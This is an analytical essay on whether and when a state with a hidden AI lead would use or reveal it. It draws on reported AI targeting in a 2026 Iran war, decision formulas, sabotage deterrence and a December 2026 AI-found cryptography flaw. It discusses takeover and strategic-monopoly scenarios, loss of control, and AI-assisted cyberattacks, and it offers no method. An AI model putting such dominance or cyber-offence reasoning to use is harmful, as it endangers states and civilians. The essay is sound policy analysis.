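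Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March to challenge the company's exclusion from military work, says Anthropic had built special versions of Claude that are less likely to refuse requests about military operations or classified documents. It lists software projects for offensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications. The complaint is weaker evidence of how widely the Pentagon used Claude, because there it relies on newspapers. It says that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, on the Pentagon's classified systems.

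One disclosure came in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over gas turbines in Mississippi that power the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The government took xAI's side and on 15 June filed a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley said that xAI's model, Grok, had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. He also said that Maven's users put nearly two billion tokens a day, or about 1.5 billion words, through AI on the Pentagon's top-secret network. He did not explain how operators had used Grok.

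Stanley's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report, quotes him as crediting Maven with the strikes and says Claude powered Maven at first. If Claude was still the only frontier model on classified systems on 9 March, Grok can hardly have contributed much in the war's first four days. Studying the bomb damage cannot settle which model was used. Perhaps the press report that Anthropic relied on was out of date, or perhaps Stanley, who was arguing that xAI should keep its power plant, credited Grok with work that Claude had done.

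None of these disclosures came from the battlefield. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. The damage from a strike doesn't show whether a person or a program proposed the target. No AI was involved in 1988 when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors.

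In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations condemned the use of AI against his country. American officials had been talking about it for eight months by then, so his speech is not evidence that Iran had detected anything on its own. Iranian intelligence may have worked out more than it has said.

Commercial models are hard to use secretly because many people know about them and have reasons to talk. Anthropic wanted to defend its restrictions, Cooper wanted to advertise speed, and the Justice Department wanted to win a case. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also watch its customers. In September, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported, citing Anthropic, that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. But Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing in which the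 company says it can't monitor its models or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them.

The exposure probably did the United States little harm. Rivals learned that American forces were using AI and roughly what for, but they did not learn that American AI was better than they had thought, because they could already test Claude and Grok or study public results.

A covert lead would differ from the 2026 case because fewer people would know of the system, it would have no customers, and officials would be under orders to keep quiet. The events of 2026 are no guide to how long such a secret would last, because the Americans hardly tried to hide that they were using AI. The failure to detect AI from its effects also proves little, since Iran had no need to deduce what Cooper had announced. Any use that stayed secret would also be missing from the record.

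### Judging how large the lead is

According to one view of cyber conflict, an advantage comes from using a capability rather than possessing it, because a detailed threat shows the defender what to fix. If no other factors mattered, a rival could learn about a lead in this field only when the holder used it.

Lohn considers the view somewhat overstated. Governments already estimate how many skilled teams each rival has and how good they are, and defenders assume that a sufficiently advanced team will get into any system with enough time. He thinks AI may make such estimates more accurate. If attackers come to rely on expert AI tools, a defender can have its own testers attack its networks with the same or similar tools. Lohn adds that the real attacker may have better data or extra skills, or may lack something the testers have, and that a supplier may deny one side the best systems. Only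 an actual attack will show whether a target is vulnerable if the tests don't settle it.

A defender that tests its networks with the best AI it has can repair only the flaws that this AI finds, and may conclude that it is safe. The larger a rival's hidden lead in AI, the more the defender overestimates its security. The rival's first attack would show the defender that it was less secure than it thought, but would reveal only as much of the rival's skill as the attack required.

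*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes military "traps", in which a move looks attractive until one thinks far enough ahead. Suppose that an attack on a weakly held port leads to disaster ten decisions later. An army that can plan only eight decisions ahead will fall into the trap and learn that its enemy can plan at least ten ahead. It would have suffered the same defeat if the enemy could plan fifty ahead. An army can therefore infer its enemy's minimum ability from results in battle but can learn little about the maximum, especially if the enemy is holding something back.

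The scale of a campaign depends on much besides AI. Cooper called the opening of the Iran campaign nearly double the scale of the American assault on Iraq in 2003. That difference reflects the aircraft and bombs available and years of spying on Iran, as well as Maven. To work out Maven's share, an analyst would need to know how many targets the same officers could have handled without it.

A rival that sees an AI lead in one field might infer a lead in others. Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the group that first reaches one important level of ability may be first to reach many. A country hit by a superhuman cyberattack would then have reason to fear superhuman weapons research too. But Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and unremarkable elsewhere.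 If the attacker's AI were spiky, the fear would be misplaced. Drexler thinks states will stay uncertain about their rivals' AI, about what those rivals know of their own, and about whether their own intelligence agencies can be trusted on either question. On his view, a state with a lead would often not know whether its rival had discovered it.

### Wonder weapons and the time to adapt

Learning of an AI lead early helps a rival only if it can respond. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A country whose defences change at that pace would gain little from discovering the lead on the first day instead of the hundredth, unless it could respond in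 some other way, such as by attacking the AI project.

Soldiers adapt much faster. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Ukraine, where both sides countered drones with jamming and plain netting. Netting works regardless of who designed the drone, so a rival can often blunt an AI-made weapon without knowing that AI was involved, let alone how good the AI was.

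How much the delay matters depends on how powerful the first weapons are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the view that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will dominate all others. People who hold this view expect AI to speed up its own development until nobody else can catch up, and then to produce new weapons of mass destruction, defences that stop a rival's nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable its means of retaliation, huge drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information worthless. If they are right, the first use of such a lead would expose it completely, but too late to help the victim.

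The claim that military use would reveal an AI lead in time for a rival to respond is most plausible when the lead is large enough to stand out but too small to end the contest. A rival would barely notice a very small lead, and would notice an overwhelming one only while losing.

There is little evidence for wonder weapons. Amadori and colleagues document what people predict, but that doesn't make the predictions more likely to come true. Generous and colleagues give figures from a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, in which accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. They calculate that, at that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that an AI system soon achieved. AI can plainly bring a field forward by decades, but this was open research on a problem with checkable answers, and it produced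 no weapon.

The same three authors say that, to the best of their knowledge, no AI breakthrough in weapons has yet threatened American military superiority. They warn that the lack of news is not reassuring, since states would hide such breakthroughs. That is true, but there would also be no news if there were no breakthroughs. They call their suggestion that adversaries may soon be generating and evaluating tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week "a reasonable guess".

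Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that the following decade brings a century of progress and missile submarines may no longer be able to hide. The factor of ten is an assumption. They also write that advances inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside", but they list as an open question whether AI will make significant discoveries there at all. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions. One recommends a large AI facility for laboratories like the one where his co-authors work, and the other comes from a company with a Pentagon contract.

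Weisiger, a political scientist, is sceptical and argues that enemies in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it sent its main attack through the Ardennes while the Allies focused elsewhere. Had the Allied generals understood sooner, they could have cut the attackers off. An AI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also doubts that any government would risk a disarming strike against a nuclear power, because a single surviving missile could destroy one of the attacker's cities.

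His evidence has the strength of coming from real wars, but nobody has yet fought a war against a far more capable AI. The Iran war offers him some support. Iran was still attacking American forces nearly nine months after the war began, although, according to a report O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington by July that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. In that war, however, AI mainly helped people sort information and choose targets faster.

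Weisiger thinks advanced AI is most likely to outperform people at cyberattack, but says it would have no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks. However, Stuxnet's makers used a human agent to get the malware into Natanz, and an AI that planned better than people might find such agents more often.

Although he doesn't discuss it, his scepticism implies that a covert lead would stay hidden longer than believers in wonder weapons expect. If AI improves an army's chances only modestly, the enemy will need to fight a great many battles to notice.

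### What each kind of use would expose

The enemy may learn about a weapon or an operation without learning about the AI behind it. The table separates the two.

| Use | What the rival soon learns about the weapon or operation | What it learns about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| New weapon designed with AI | That it exists and what it does; how it works, if it leaves wreckage | Little at first |
| Autonomous forces in large numbers | That they exist, what they do and roughly how many there are; how they work, from captured machines | That AI controls them, and a minimum for its ability |
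| Cyber operations | Often nothing; after discovery, what they do and how | Little from one attack, more from a campaign |
| Planning and intelligence support | Only the results | Almost nothing |

**New weapons.** The wreckage of a new weapon won't show whether people or machines designed it, since a coating absorbs radar equally well either way. An odd shape may be a hint, and Generous and colleagues mention AI-assisted designs at NASA that have been called "alien". But an odd shape doesn't prove an AI lead, because anybody can use design software that produces one.

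First use would expose a weapon at once, but it would reveal an AI lead only after several surprising weapons had appeared in quick succession. One such weapon would look like the product of a long secret programme, while three unrelated ones within two years would be much harder to explain without AI. Big research projects used to need many experts, whose absence other scientists could notice, as a Soviet physicist did in 1942 when American journals stopped printing nuclear research. AI may remove that clue, because a few people with a data centre can do the research. Generous and colleagues estimate that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers, a problem that matters for breaking codes, costs a few hundred dollars. Physical weapons still need test ranges and factories, which satellites can photograph.

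The argument for immediate exposure is strongest for autonomous forces. If thousands of drones keep coordinating their attacks while the defender jams every radio link to their operators, the defender will know within days that software is controlling them. It will also capture some of the drones. Lohn warns that copying an AI model could be almost as damaging as stealing everything its makers trained it on, so capturing a drone might give the defender some of the technology as well as reveal it. But a small drone probably can't carry the holder's best system, so a captured one would show only a minimum for the holder's capability.

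Fielding large numbers of machines would be evidence of manufacturing capacity as well as AI. Weisiger expects such forces to lose machines so quickly that they would be limited by how fast they could replace them. Amodei notes that armies already use partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, so a rival would have to compare performance before concluding that anyone was ahead. Large-scale first use would quickly reveal a substantial lead, but not its full size.

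**Cyber operations.** A single intrusion may go unnoticed for years, and a victim that finds it may not know whom to blame. Lohn points out that if Russian and Chinese attackers use the same AI to write their code, investigators will find it harder to tell them apart by that code. He adds that an attacker could tell its AI to imitate someone else's habits. Motives, rented servers and intercepted conversations would still provide clues, and AI could help investigators put them together faster.

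The holder's temptation to attack often may be the greater danger to its secret. If AI makes attack tools easy to replace, the holder has little reason to use them sparingly, and each attack gives defenders another chance to catch one and compare it with the rest. A quiet theft of information would probably not expose the lead, but a campaign that broke into many well-guarded networks and did visible damage probably would within weeks or months, once the victims had shared what they knew.

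Using AI for planning and intelligence support would not reveal a lead at once. The enemy would attribute better plans to a better general and better intelligence to a spy. Neither leaves wreckage to examine, and the holder can choose which advice to act on. The enemy could infer the AI's role only from a long series of successes that no staff of human officers could plausibly have managed, and if the AI's advantage is modest, the war may end first. If the operations of 2026 are any guide, the rival is more likely to hear of the AI from somebody on the holder's own side.

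## When the holder of an AI lead would use it

Some military uses of an AI lead would reveal it much sooner than others, so the holder has some choice over how much to expose. Axelrod's threshold rule is a reasonable starting point for deciding when to use the lead. Under this rule, the holder should act when the stakes, s, are at least w(P − S)V, the value of the lead multiplied by the added risk of losing it.

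Nobody can measure these quantities for an AI lead, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and that w is 0.9. Let S be 0.1, as it might be after an open attack that alarmed every rival. If P is 0.9, because the lead would otherwise be likely to last, the lead is worth about 18.6. The expected loss from exposure is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 18.6, or about 13.4, so the holder should use the lead only for stakes of 16 or more. If a rival is about to overtake the holder, or somebody is about to leak the secret, P might be 0.3. The lead is then worth about 11.8 and the expected loss is about 2.1, so the holder should use it for stakes of 4 or more.

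A government that had been content to wait could suddenly rush to use its AI lead if a spy reported that its rival had nearly caught up. A rival that is catching up therefore has a reason to appear further behind than it is.

The persistence of an AI lead is easy to misjudge, because the lead can last longer than exclusive access to any one ability. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source who mentions estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind American AI. If both countries advance at the same speed, each new American ability stays exclusive for about 90 days, but the lead may last for years. The holder should therefore use any single such ability at almost any opportunity, but may have good reason to protect the lead.

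### Leads that grow and tools that can be replaced

In Axelrod's model, a holder who keeps a secret in reserve may lose it but can't improve it. The holder of an AI lead, however, can use its systems to help build better ones. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way.

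Suppose that the lead becomes more useful by a factor g in each year that it stays hidden, and stops growing in a year when the holder uses it. Then gP replaces P, and the rule becomes s ≥ w(gP − S)V. Growth of 10 per cent a year raises the threshold for a lasting lead from 16 to 32. If growth exceeds about 23 per cent a year, wgP is greater than 1 and the holder always gains by waiting another year. No government would wait for ever, so in that case the formula leaves out whatever would end the growth, such as a limit to what research can achieve or an attack by a rival.

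A lead can also produce new tools faster than rivals expose the old ones, so losing any one tool matters little, as with a software flaw that is easily replaced. But each use gives the rival another chance to notice the lead behind the tool. Suppose that each use lowers the lead's chance of lasting the year only from 0.9 to 0.85. The lead is then worth about 45, because the holder can use it repeatedly, and the threshold is 4. The holder therefore wouldn't use it for a trivial gain, because even a small risk of losing something so valuable outweighs that gain.

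| Situation | P | S | Value of the lead | Lowest stakes for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting lead, used openly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Lead about to be overtaken or leaked | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 4 |
| Lasting lead that grows 10 per cent a year while hidden | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22.0 | 32 |
| Lasting lead, used through replaceable tools | 0.9 | 0.85 | 45.5 | 4 |

One holder can be in several rows at once. It might spend software flaws freely while keeping a drone force in its hangars.

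### A use that ends the contest

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most disputes, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could do as it liked with its adversaries.

Under subnuclear dominance the contest continues, so exposing a technology still gives rivals a chance to counter or copy it. A strategic monopoly would give them no later chance to do either, so the holder would no longer need to worry about exposure. It would instead have to judge whether the attack would work the first time, without a full trial.

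Let doing nothing be worth 0, success 1 and failure −L, with most of the loss coming from retaliation. The attempt is better than doing nothing only if its chance of success is above L/(1 + L). If failure is five times as bad as success is good, the chance of success must be above 83 per cent, and against a nuclear power L is probably much larger than 5. An attack that has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each of 100 missile launchers, independently, has only a 37 per cent chance of disabling them all. Raising that to 83 per cent would require about 99.8 per cent reliability on each launcher. The holder can't rehearse on the real launchers, and a simulation will include any mistakes its designers have made about the enemy. Peacetime tests can miss faults even in a country's own weapons, as when the American navy failed to discover that its torpedoes ran too deep.

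Persistence still affects the timing. Suppose that another year of preparation would raise the chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, with L at 5. An attempt now is worth 0.4. An attempt next year is worth 0.7, multiplied by wP to account for the delay and the risk of losing the lead. With P at 0.9, the later attempt is worth about 0.57 today, so the holder should wait. With P at 0.3, it is worth about 0.19, so the holder should act now, even if its own experts want another year to prepare. This assumes that losing the lead would leave the holder no worse off than before. A government that expected to be dominated if it lost the lead would have more reason to act early.

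In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr doubts that such a moment will come. He expects very capable AI to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, and notes that scientists must still validate discoveries and factories must still make things. If he is right, there will always be a next period, and the ordinary threshold rule applies throughout. He argues mostly from general reasoning, with some support from the cautious behavior of the two leading powers, neither of which was acting as if a decisive moment were close when he wrote.

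### Sabotage by a rival

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. With Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, they argue that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The builder could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first by hacking in to spoil the training of its models and, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres.

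Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a form of deterrence in which states threaten to attack a rival's AI project while it is under way. The name comes from the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers, which deter by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Because MAIM depends on acting during the project, a state has to know roughly how far its rival has got. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states, and they propose ways to keep it stable, including agreed ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

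In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's progress in AI would be hard to observe. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they cannot photograph a better algorithm, which may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had cost far less than its American counterparts. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for analysts to follow, and the work to be spread across many laboratories. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it.

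He writes that, as a result, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing scheme and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new design until it is too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this, but reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections backed by the threat of sabotage would improve it. They also think there would be time to react. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, and they say that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

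The first half of that reply is fair, since abandoning MAIM would not let everybody see what their rivals are doing. The second half assumes that somebody notices the automated research when it begins. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that wants to stop advanced AI development well before that point, argues that the case for inspections is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it would get them only if the threat were already credible. MIRI would rather draw the line at activities that are easier to watch, such as making advanced chips. Arnold's objection seems the stronger one when the lead is covert, because the rival doesn't know the size of what it is supposed to sabotage.

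The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that blocking a few suppliers could stop the flow of chips. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. MIRI reports that players in war games often slow each other's AI projects through sabotage, but that its writer has not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped a project. The number of targets probably explains some of the disagreement. Training is much easier to interrupt when it is concentrated in a few giant buildings than when it is spread over a continent, so a state that fears attack will spread it out.

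### Hiding and hurrying

Fear of sabotage changes both probabilities in the threshold rule. A rival that discovers the lead may wreck it, so S falls and the holder has more reason to hide it. A rival may also strike on suspicion, so P falls even if the holder does nothing, which gives the holder more reason to act soon. In the example of a lasting lead, lowering S from 0.1 to 0 leaves the threshold at 16. If suspicion also lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold drops to 8. The pressure to act soon is stronger here because open use was already likely to end the lead.

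Successful concealment would raise P again. Arnold expects states to try it, and to spread false information that understates their progress. But a rival that expects this would get little reassurance from seeing no signs of progress. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack once it believes superintelligence is near, and concludes that it should attack first.

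The holder might first target its rivals' means of sabotage. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have argued that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could use the system to prevent the attack. This might be meant defensively, but a rival whose cyber units or missiles began to fail could hardly tell it from the start of a bid for dominance.

Protecting data centres can look either defensive or hostile. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, scatter and harden parts of its AI industry so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state which hardens its projects while refusing inspections would confirm its hostile intentions. Mazarr's advice is safer once a rival believes the pledges that go with it. Until then, the construction may cause the alarm it is meant to guard against.

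### The case against racing, and how to show restraint

The prospect of a decisive AI lead would give rivals the strongest reason to destroy the project, and its builders the strongest reason to skip precautions and risk losing control of it. Racing for a lead that would not be decisive carries many of the same risks for a smaller gain. Racing is worthwhile only if the lead is decisive, the project survives sabotage and the builders keep control. The racer also has to recognise when it has won, and a government can't tell whether its lead is large enough to rely on unless it can measure it.

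This argument is better advice for both sides together than for either one alone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Mazarr's RAND group as observing that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme under threat as by having the enemy wreck it. A government that believes this will continue its programme and hope to avoid sabotage. Secrecy also weakens the argument, since rivals can't sabotage a project they haven't noticed, although the danger of losing control of the AI is the same whether or not the project is secret.

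Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and society-wide preparation for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. He also suggests that the United States use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not conclude it means to subjugate them.

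A state can show that kind of restraint only with a capability others know about. The holder would have to reveal the capability, convince others that it works, and then visibly not use it. It would suffer much of the harm of exposure in return for an uncertain amount of trust. Its restraint could be more convincing if it also helped others defend themselves. Something similar happened in December 2026, though restraint between states was not its stated purpose.

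### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

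The companies had told the US government first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption in general, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. American intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

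The NSA asked the companies to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but according to the Reuters report all three stopped, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. In it, the companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. A rival that knew the dates could compare them with the companies' public releases and estimate how far ahead the hidden models were.

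Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA and two other agencies acknowledged discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and that the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He expected criminals to be unable to exploit it.

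An intelligence service can use such a weakness to read other people's messages, or it can warn everybody to replace the faulty method, which gradually puts an end to the reading. The NSA's job includes both. In the terms of the threshold rule, three things favoured the warning:

- Persistence looked low. The companies pointed out that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research, and two of them had just found weaknesses separately, though the statement doesn't say they were the same ones.
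- Somebody had started to talk. News of a pause at OpenAI appeared on 30 November, two days before the official warning, which came sooner than the companies had expected.
- The harm from a rival's having the same secret, the term c in the rule for Window, was large, because Americans keep so much of their own business behind the same mathematics.

This example fits only loosely, because cryptographers commonly warn the owners of a broken system before publishing, and the same sequence of events could have come from habit. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA used the weaknesses to read any messages between the summer and December, or whether it still does. The warning doesn't stop it from reading messages whose senders haven't switched yet. If the flaws affect the keys that protect messages, traffic recorded earlier may stay readable even after everyone has switched.

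The companies and agencies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and roughly what they affected, but concealed how they worked. The disclosure was credible because Britain vouched for it and because both companies sped up the replacement of their own cryptography by years, to the first half of 2027. Rival governments learned that using AI to search for such weaknesses was likely to succeed, much as governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. They could also look for hints in the encryption methods that the NSA wanted removed from its networks, though the agency may have listed some for other reasons.

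The public had trouble judging such a vague warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards two days before the government's announcement, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

A pause leaves less new work to steal but does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same mathematics, so its value depends on which is more likely to expose the secret. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the report's sources added that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when China was perhaps 90 days behind. That comparison exaggerates the loss, since the pause covered only cryptography and the 90 days refer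 to AI in general. In cryptography, though, a rival that kept working could have closed much of the gap.

### A company's reasons and a state's

A company that finds a flaw in the internet's cryptography gains from an orderly repair, because its customers, its bank and its own trade secrets depend on the same methods. It also gains from being known to have found the flaw, and it has no enemy whose messages it wants to read. A government at war would weigh the matter differently, because a single intercepted order can suddenly become more valuable, and because the government can accept a risk to its citizens' privacy that a company could never defend to its customers.

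A company also makes money from an AI lead mainly by selling access to the system, and anyone who buys access can learn a good deal about what it does. The lead is therefore secret only between building a model and releasing it, and delaying the release keeps it secret for longer. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret system of regulation. Each model held back this way slightly widens the gap between what American companies have and what the world can see.

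In December the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at important results. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should decide who sees such work and when. Under such rules, a company would make the discovery and the state would decide on its first use. But secrecy would still depend on the company's staff, including foreigners who might lose access to their own results. Researchers were already complaining to one another about the pause, and reporters knew about it by early December.

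### Four predictions

The simplest prediction is that the holder will wait for a decisive moment. Waiting requires a lead that is safe from leaks and rivals, and preferably still growing. It also requires that a few possible crises matter far more than the rest, and that the holder trust a system that has never been used in combat. Secure leads are probably uncommon among commercial laboratories, which plan to sell what they build and employ people who talk to journalists. A government project with few staff and no customers would have a more secure lead.

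The holder of an AI lead is likely to use it early if it expects to lose the lead soon whatever it does, or if it fears sabotage. A war that is going badly has the same effect because it raises the stakes, and few governments facing defeat would save a working weapon for a later conflict. The prospect of being overtaken is a reason to hurry only because a lead that will soon disappear is less worth saving. The holder has a reason to hold back if using the lead would help the rival catch up, by showing it what to copy, and the holder expects to suffer once the rival has caught up.

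A third possibility is that the holder will disclose part of its lead to deter rivals. Green and Long's conditions for disclosure, a ready substitute and a slow rival, are often present, since a lead produces substitutes and large defence bureaucracies adapt slowly. But disclosure may lead rivals to imitate the technology or sabotage the project. It therefore makes most sense when rivals have already guessed most of the truth, or when the AI project is too well protected for them to stop. Rivals had guessed part of the truth before the December announcement, but the announcement is poor evidence for deterrence because the companies and agencies were trying to get a weakness repaired.

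In peacetime, deniable use is probably the most likely course, because it lets a state gain something every year while keeping its lead for a crisis. In the example where such use lowers the chance of keeping the lead only from 0.9 to 0.85, the holder could give up almost 60 per cent of the gain from each operation and still do as well as it would by using the lead openly. The policy lasts only while the rival accepts other explanations and the holder is content with partial gains. Outsiders cannot distinguish a state that follows this policy well from one that is waiting for a decisive moment or one that has no lead.
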